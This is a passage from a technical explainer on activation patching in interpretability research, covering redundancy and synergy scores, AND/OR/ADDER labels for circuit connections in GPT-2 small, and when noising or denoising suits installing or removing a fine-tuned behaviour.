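| X | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.47 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
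| Z | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

That is an advantage over the two sweeps, which assigned no effect to W and X. But the values alone could also come from four heads whose effects are additive.

The last three columns follow *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026), which records the range of a component's contributions as well as its contribution alone. Redundancy is a component's gain alone minus its smallest gain, and synergy is its largest gain minus its gain alone. Y has a redundancy of 0.7, W and X each have a synergy of 0.7, and Z has neither. This profile is still incomplete, because W's redundancy is 0 even though Y can replace W and X together.

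Aghilar and colleagues also show that scoring pairs isn't always enough. If an output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are on, some standard interaction scores are 0 for every pair, and others have misleading values of ±1/4.

Both methods require testing all 2^n combinations of n components for an exact answer. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small, and they report separating redundant backup heads from pairs that work together. With 1,008 components, one has to sample. A hundred random orders of the components would take about 100,000 runs, a fifth as many as testing all pairs. But sampling can miss the one combination in which a component is useless, and so make the component look less replaceable than it is.

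### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues combine noising and denoising in an automated search that scores the connections between components rather than the components themselves. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They studied GPT-2 small on three tasks. One is the name task about John and Mary. In another, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and in the third it has to choose "themselves" after a sentence about many girls. They used three search methods:

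- ACDC is a greedy search that works backwards from the output.
- EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients.
- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep.

To check the labels on the name task, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR connection did very little, but this is weaker evidence because a connection gets the OR label only if noising did not detect it.

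The gate types also fit the functions of the components they joined. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, one kind of head needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that look at the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

Chen and colleagues then compared circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed fewer alternative paths. The difference was largest with EAP, which finds no OR connections by noising. When the circuits had to perform the task without the rest of the model, the combined ones did about as well as the noising ones, and both did better than the denoising ones. Chen and colleagues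 acknowledge that this makes the practical advantage of their method hard to demonstrate.

The combined circuits also varied less between 30 runs with different random seeds. On the name task, two noising circuits differed from each other in more connections than two combined circuits did:

| Circuit size | Extra differences, ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 connections | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
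| 5,000 connections | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to larger circuits containing more OR gates. But as a share of circuit size, the figure falls from 3.4% to 2.5% for ACDC and rises only from 8.4% to 10.2% for EdgePruning. Most of the increase therefore reflects the number of connections.

The labels also depend on how many connections each direction keeps. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising one, it leaves out some additive connections, which then look like AND. If it is much larger, additive connections look like OR. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140, found the mislabelling acceptable when the sizes were about equal, and matched the sizes from then on.

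The noising circuit consists of the AND and ADDER connections, and the denoising circuit consists of the OR and ADDER connections. Matching the sizes of the two circuits therefore forces the number of AND connections to equal the number of OR connections, whatever the model is like. This makes the nearly equal AND and OR counts that Chen and colleagues report for ACDC poor evidence about GPT-2. In patching between two models, D and N are already on the same scale, so it's better to use the same cut-off for both and let the counts differ.

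### Does the method recover every gate?

Chen and colleagues say that their framework can fully identify the three gates. Their analysis assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, so nested gates are the natural test. Suppose that G switches on if A and B are both on, and that R, which connects to the output, switches on if either G or C is on. Applying their rules gives these labels, if the greedy searches test A before B:

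| Connection | Correct label | Each connection tested alone | Greedy, C to R first | Greedy, G to R first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to G | AND | Not found | AND | Not found |
| B to G | AND | Not found | ADDER | OR |
| G to R | OR | OR | ADDER | OR |
| C to R | OR | OR | OR | ADDER |

Testing each connection alone correctly identifies the outer gate but misses the inner one, as in the earlier nested cases. A greedy search can find all four connections if it tests them in a favourable order, but it labels two of them wrongly. Wrong ADDER labels appear even without nesting. In a simple OR gate, greedy noising keeps one connection and denoising finds both, so the connection found by both searches is labelled ADDER.

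The claim of full recovery therefore holds for separate gates next to the output if the search tests each connection alone, but not for circuits in general. The study also compares two prompts in a single model. Changed weights and mismatched coordinates could add more errors to the labels when the comparison is between two models.

Later work relies on these labels. *CLUE* (2025) uses them to decide which parts of a model to change in unlearning, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses them to study how circuits relate to further training. *CLUE* treats additive connections as OR in the circuit to be forgotten and as AND in the circuit to be preserved. This is cautious because removing an OR gate requires removing all its connections, and preserving an AND gate requires keeping them all. But if the search never found A and B, a developer who removed the path through C would leave the knowledge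 available through the other path.

### What a one-way result supports

Many studies of two models patch in only one direction. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reported recovering about 91–94% of fine-tuned performance on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The researchers trained two LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. The task adapter learned from correct answers, while the geometry adapter learned only to bring the model's internal representations of the numbers closer to ideal circles.

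For each of 1,074 questions, the researchers compared the base and fine-tuned residual streams at the last token after layer 18. They found the directions along which the two differed most, then copied the fine-tuned model's values along those directions into the base model:

| Directions copied | Accuracy, task adapter | D | Accuracy, geometry adapter | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 0 | 36.3% | 0 |
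| 1 | 54.1% | 0.50 | 49.2% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 57.3% | 0.59 | 53.7% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 65.5% | 0.82 | 68.9% | 0.88 |
| 64 | 71.3% | 0.98 | 73.0% | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned model | 71.9% | 1 | 73.3% | 1 |

This is a cumulative insertion curve. The 16 directions closed 82% and 88% of the gap, while 16 random directions gave only 36.5% accuracy. The 16 directions that closed the gap mainly carry the sum of the starting month's number and the offset (for four months after June, 6 + 4 = 10). Replacing their values with the average over all questions with the same sum still gave 62.9% and 60.5% accuracy.

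The experiment therefore shows that these directions are enough to produce most of the improvement when everything else comes from the base model. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model needs them, because the researchers did not copy the base model's values into the fine-tuned model on this task. N could be close to 1 if the improved sum exists only along these directions, or close to 0 if later layers can also get it from elsewhere.

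Here, one can calculate the missing noising score, N, by patching the complement. This means copying everything except the 16 directions from the fine-tuned model into the base model after layer 18, including the full states at all other tokens. Each adapter changes only one early layer, so the layers after 18 are identical in the two models. They would therefore receive the same input as in the missing noising experiment, and N would be 1 minus the share of the gap that this patch closes.

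In the same study, copying only the circular number representations that the geometry adapter had learned to improve raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, a D of about 0.03. This low D supports only the researchers' conclusion that these representations aren't sufficient by themselves. The fine-tuned model might still depend on them, together with the clearer representation of the sum.

### Choosing a direction for the purpose

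If the goal is to install a behaviour in the base model, the final test has to be denoising, because it shows the effect in the model being changed. But a denoising sweep is a poor way to search for AND-like changes. It's better to insert a whole group that includes the components noising found, then remove members that add nothing. Chen and colleagues show that when gates are separate, the smallest sufficient set contains every member of each AND gate, every additive component and one member of each OR gate.

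To remove a behaviour from the fine-tuned model, the final test has to be noising, but denoising is better for finding the interchangeable paths, all of which have to be removed. The smallest set that has to be removed contains every OR member, every additive component and only one member of each AND. Quiet backups can restore the behaviour after the first removal, so a second noising sweep is especially important.

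Listing every path that fine-tuning changed requires both the noising and denoising sweeps, second sweeps from more than one starting point, and joint patches. The smallest set of components that installs or removes a behaviour is not a complete list, because it excludes working alternatives by definition. Even if the insertion and removal curves both close the whole gap between the models, the list may omit a path that shares a component with one already found.
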